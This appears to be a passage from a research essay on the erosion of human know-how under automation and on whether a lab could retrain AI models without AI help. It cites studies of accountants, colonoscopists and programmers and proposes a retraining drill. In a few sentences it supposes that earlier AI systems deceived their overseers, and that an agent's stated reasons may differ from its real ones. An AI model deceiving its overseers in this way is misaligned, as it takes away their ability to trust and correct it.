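The closest case to a restart after automation comes from an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the firm used a program for seven years to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The work involves tracking how each asset loses value under accounting rules and under tax rules, which often give different figures. When the firm dropped the program to simplify its computer systems, its accountants found that they had forgotten how to do the job by hand.

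The researchers discovered this by accident in November 2016, when they were asking general questions about automation and three experienced accountants told them they were struggling. They held 25 interviews with 16 people, including managers. One accountant described "feeling uncertain regarding how one should carry out the task". Official guidance was thin and accountants had always learned this work mainly from experience, so the firm made them relearn it by doing it, which was slow.

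Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that as the accountants came to trust the program, they paid less attention to what it was doing, to maintaining their skills and to checking its results. None of this showed while the program was running, so staff and managers could both miss it.

The case is good evidence that experienced people can lose a skill without leaving their jobs, but weak evidence of how fast skills fade, because nobody had measured the accountants' skill before they began using the software and the researchers had to rely on people's memories. The work is also very different from building AI, since it is routine and accountants at other firms still knew how to do it. If every AI laboratory had automated the same work, none of them could ask another laboratory for help.

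*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "capability debris" for skills that do not return on their own after an organization removes an AI system. The idea is plausible, but the paper adds little independent evidence because it relies partly on *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), an earlier paper about the same accounting software. Frimpong also points out that Amazon abandoned an AI recruiting tool, but no verified public account shows how this affected its recruiters' judgment. Few people study an organization after it has switched a system off.

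### Endoscopists working without AI again

Studies of doctors provide the measurements that the accounting case lacks. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. They counted only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before it arrived and 648 in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these procedures before AI arrived and 22.4 percent after. The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

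*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a study in Norway, found no clear decline in polyp detection after doctors stopped using AI. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of procedures before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterward. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell back to 36.3 percent without it. That final rate was no real improvement on their first once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

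A modest loss of skill would fit both studies, because their confidence intervals overlap. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89. The AI had not improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it.

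The doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves, and the AI only highlighted areas on a screen. Their position was similar to that of an engineer who lets AI point out bugs but does not hand over the whole project. People probably lose more skill when they hand over more of the job, though this is an inference. If so, these studies understate the risk for AI laboratories.

### Learning to code with AI help

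A rebuilding team would include younger staff who had never done the work without AI, and they may have less skill to lose. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study connected with Anthropic, tested how AI help affects learning in 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a software library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that was able to write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

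The programmers with AI help scored 17 percent lower on the quiz, and on average they had not finished the task significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who let it write or debug their code averaged less than 40 percent, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65 percent or more. But the researchers sorted the AI users into six groups of only two to seven people, and the programmers had chosen their own approach, so better learners may just be more likely to ask questions.

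The trial lasted about an hour and tested whether people learned a new skill, not whether they lost an old one. The assistant was GPT-4o, an older chat model, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, since agents do more of the work unprompted. The quiz result on debugging matters most for rebuilding AI, because a team training a model without AI would spend much of its time working out why things failed. But Trio is a small library with public instructions, and a large training run is far more complicated.

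Larger or more recent studies also link AI use to weaker performance or slower improvement, but they cannot show that AI was the cause, because people chose whether to use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, against 3.86 for people who had not asked. Those who asked may have been slower to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those on the rosters of elite contests. Those contests ban AI, so they admit people who have kept practicing, whatever tools they use at home. A laboratory could similarly use an exam without AI when it hires or promotes people.

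### A model of how shared knowledge could collapse

All of these studies follow individuals. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens to a whole community when its members learn less. The model is theoretical and not fitted to data. In it, a good decision takes both general knowledge, which the community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system and also learns something that could help others. If AI fixes the bug, the programmer still gets a working system, but the community misses the general lesson.

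In simplified notation, general knowledge changes from one period to the next like this:

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + gEₜ) + d

X is how precisely the community knows the general facts, E is the total effort it puts into learning, g is how much shared knowledge each unit of effort yields, and d is how much the world changes in each period. Suppose X is 10, g is 1 and d is 0.02. If the community puts in 5 units of effort, X rises to about 11.5 in the next period. If people put in only 1 unit because they get good AI advice, X falls to about 9.

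The fall can then reinforce itself. Knowledge of one's own situation is of little use without general knowledge, so people with less general knowledge also gain less from learning. The extent of the decline depends on how strongly people respond to a smaller reward. The critical value in the model is an elasticity of 4, at which people cut their effort by about a third when the payoff from extra effort falls by 10 percent. Below this value, better AI reduces a community's general knowledge but never eliminates it. Above it, a community that starts with too little general knowledge eventually loses all of it, and once AI advice is accurate enough, this happens to every community.

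Acemoglu and colleagues found that moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in the long run, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off. They also found that better sharing of what people learn always helps. They derive a policy of temporarily halting such AI and then permanently capping its accuracy, which the MIT Stone Center summarizes in *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026).

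*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse in Acemoglu and colleagues' model depends, that AI might produce general knowledge itself, and that the proposed policy is politically infeasible. The second objection became stronger in October 2026, when OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Acemoglu and colleagues considered a version in which AI adds knowledge, and found that some knowledge then survives a collapse. That knowledge would help a team rebuilding AI only if people could understand it without AI.

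Another critic, Robbins, points out in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations. Each group makes its choice and disappears, so nobody older is around to teach. This is a serious omission for the study of know-how, since new weapon designers learned mostly from experienced ones. The model does suggest that professions with compulsory training are safer, because their members cannot cut their learning as much. A laboratory could require such training much more easily than a government could cap the accuracy of AI.

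The model is only loosely related to rebuilding AI. In it, general knowledge loses value as the world changes, but a team reproducing an old AI model would need old knowledge, which would be as useful for that as ever. The model better fits a team trying to catch up with the latest methods. A laboratory also benefits when its employees teach one another, so it has more reason to invest in learning than the model's isolated individuals. Both points are inferences, and they count against applying the collapse result to rebuilding AI.

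### How AI differs from warheads and rockets

A laboratory can copy its code, its training logs and its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) exactly and cheaply, so nothing can be lost in copying the way the impurity was lost from Fogbank. It can also run one saved set of weights on as many suitable machines as it has, whereas NASA could not have launched a new series of Moon rockets with the few F-1 engines it had in storage. If the laboratory's newest models failed or became suspect, its staff could rebuild with the help of an older one. They would have to work without AI only if they had lost the older models too, or could not trust them, so a complete loss is much less likely than the loss of Fogbank was.

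AI developers can also train a model, look at the result and train another, because they face nothing like the moratorium on nuclear tests. This lets engineers develop judgment by comparing predictions with outcomes, as weapon designers did. The largest training runs are too expensive to repeat often, but small ones can be repeated often.

It is easier to test what a model can do than whether people can trust it. If people were rebuilding AI because earlier systems had deceived them, they would need to know whether the new system was deceiving them too, and current methods for detecting deception are imperfect. They could end up unable to agree on whether to trust it, just as the physicists who built early gravitational-wave detectors could not agree on whether the detectors worked.

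Chips are physical, and their case closely resembles the nuclear ones. In *Academia x Industry* (2026), Lee, Zhang and colleagues, who work on chip design at Meta, New York University and Stanford, write that every chip company depends on knowledge that exists only in its engineers' heads. An engineer may know why a design can safely break a timing rule, or how to get around power problems in a particular manufacturing process. Each specialist knows a small part of the job, a new chip can take years, and a mistake in a finished chip costs far more to fix than a mistake in software.

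Laboratories would still have their chips after losing AI, so a team could start training at once. If the data centers were gone too, the team would have to wait for new ones, and the delay might be closer to the one for plutonium pits. No study supports an estimate of the time needed in either case. Past restarts are a poor guide because much of the time they took went into buildings and equipment that an AI laboratory might still have.

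Lee and colleagues also think that AI changes how unwritten knowledge is lost. When an engineer left, coworkers used to retain fragments of that person's knowledge that they had picked up in code reviews and debugging sessions. If AI does that work, anything the engineer never wrote down is lost. They propose recording this knowledge in a form that AI can use. This would help the next AI system, but it would help people working without AI only if they could read it too.

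Code shows which settings an engineer chose and logs show how the training went, but even complete files may not record why the engineer chose those settings or what had failed before. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that published science similarly omits failed attempts and much of the craft of laboratory work. They cite a 2016 experiment in which a computer model trained partly on chemists' unpublished failures did better than experienced chemists at picking conditions for making new compounds. They are writing about physical experiments, but records of failed training runs are probably worth saving too.

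AI agents might even improve the record, because a laboratory can save everything an agent writes while it works, which is more than any engineer puts in a notebook. But that record would be enormous, and an agent's stated reason for a choice may not be the real one.

The most worrying difference is that an AI laboratory could lose skills without warning. The plants that made Fogbank and pits stopped work in 1989, so anyone could date the loss. An AI laboratory whose staff are losing their skills keeps producing models, perhaps faster than ever. Rohde calls this "capability masking", meaning that managers see the work continuing and assume their people could still do it themselves. Rohde's paper argues from other people's research, but Shen and Tamkin's trial contains a small example. Every programmer with AI finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 without it ran out of time. The group with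 AI learned less, but a manager who saw only the finished programs would have preferred that group.

Laboratories could also run short of future experts. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people become experts by doing routine work, so companies that automate junior jobs will later lack senior staff. They add that experts have an incentive to write down what they know to train the AI that replaces them. Both claims come from theory. A later team might benefit from anything the experts write down, much as the Marshall engineers benefited from Rocketdyne's records on the F-1, but only if the company keeps a version that people can read.

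### Are old skills simply replaced?

An essay on the website TechTrenches argues that software engineers are losing their skills in the same way that the defense industry lost the ability to make weapons, and on an identical timeline. The claim about timelines is too strong, since AI has been writing large amounts of code for only a few years, while the gap in Fogbank production lasted 19 years. One reader of the essay retypes every line of code that an AI suggests, to allow time to notice mistakes.

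The usual reply is that old skills always disappear and people are better off for it. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points to a long history of similar alarms about human thinking. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) disagree with this reply but state it well in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They write that few physicists can derive the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does, yet science has carried on.

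That history is good evidence that people usually gain from a new tool, but weak evidence that they could manage without it, because societies have rarely had to give up a useful tool. When the accounting firm gave one up, its staff struggled.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that AI, unlike earlier tools, can take over a task without leaving anyone who understands it. When earlier tools led most people to stop doing a task, specialists, toolmakers and teachers usually still understood it, and others could question them. Those tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can check the results too. Mathematicians argued about whether the first computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem counted as a proof, and they came to accept it partly because people had devised the strategy and could understand the program. An AI-generated proof may have no strategy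 that anyone has understood.

This is the best reason to think the historical cases understate the problem, but it describes what AI could do, not what has happened. AI can also teach, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain real understanding with its help. In the historical cases, having specialists did not always preserve a skill. A few specialists at Y-12 knew how to make Fogbank, but the skill lapsed when they left.

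Heidari and Mohseni use the term "capability retention" for a community's ability to keep using its skills "without becoming wholly dependent on a particular AI system". To preserve it, they want junior researchers to do skill-building work without AI until they are competent. Examiners would then check whether people can defend their work unaided. An exam can establish that someone understands how to train a model, but a laboratory can only find out whether a team can train one by having it try.

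### Retraining a small model by hand

A laboratory could test whether people can rebuild AI without AI by choosing a small language model that it trained before it relied on AI, and asking eight engineers to train it again without AI help. The laboratory would still have the original weights, so the team could compare the new model with the old one. No laboratory seems to have published such an exercise, so the design below is an inference from the historical cases.

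The ban would be hard to enforce. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did after stricter warnings. The researchers got a clean comparison only after moving to a platform that let them record people's screens. Engineers who use AI all day might break the rule out of habit, so the laboratory should give them computers that cannot reach an AI system.

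The team would begin by looking for unrecorded dependencies, since Fogbank failed because of one. AI may have contributed in ways that nobody thinks of as AI help, such as filtering the training data, grading the model's answers, or writing a program that copies files between machines. The engineers could list every program and data set they know they use and find out who or what made each one. The list would omit dependencies they don't know about, which they would find only when something broke.

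The next step is a pilot run. If the engineers use the cleaned data that the laboratory saved, the run may succeed even if nobody remembers how to clean data. Y-12's pilot plant would have had the same weakness if it had used old stock. The team should prepare at least some of the data again from the raw text. For the same reason, some of the engineers should write the training program from a description, without looking at the original code.

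Missing suppliers could stop the work even if the team has the skills it needs. The original chips may be out of production, volunteers may have stopped maintaining a piece of free software, and the company that hired people to rate the model's answers may have closed. NASA had this problem when the only company that made its rayon shut down. The team should record how long it takes to replace a missing supplier separately from the time it spends relearning.

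The laboratory should also start work on a fallback on the first day. Two of the engineers could train a simpler model or use different chips while the others try to reproduce the original. NNSA had no fallback ready when it failed to reproduce Fogbank.

Veterans would answer questions but would not volunteer anything. The younger engineers would try first and write down every question they had to ask. Each question would reveal a gap in the records, like those Collins found in papers about the TEA laser. The engineers would also predict the result of every run before it finished, so the laboratory could see whether their judgment was improving.

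If a job takes twelve weeks and the records show that the original staff needed four, the eight-week delay alone reveals little about its cause. A log of the cause of each lost day might show that the team lost five weeks to waiting for parts and permissions, two to gaps in the records, and one to lost skills. The laboratory would then know to spend its money on spare parts before training courses. GAO's audits did not break down the delay in pit production this way.

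Matching the old model's test scores would not be enough to show that the exercise succeeded. The explosive from the Holston plant met its written specification, but the parts made from it were still unreliable. The team should give both models tasks that were not in the original tests and look for differences.

Even if a team fully succeeded in retraining a small, well-documented model without AI, that would be weak evidence that people could rebuild the largest models. A successful test of the F-1's gas generator could not show that the whole engine would work. Similarly, large training runs may have faults that appear only at full size or after weeks of training. A failure would be more informative, because a team that cannot retrain the small model almost certainly cannot retrain a large one.

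The laboratory would learn more by repeating the exercise every year with different engineers and the same model. If each team took longer than the last, that would warn of lost know-how, as a plant closure used to. The results would also give a rough rate of skill retention, measured on people who had stopped doing the work, which economists never had for ships or aircraft.
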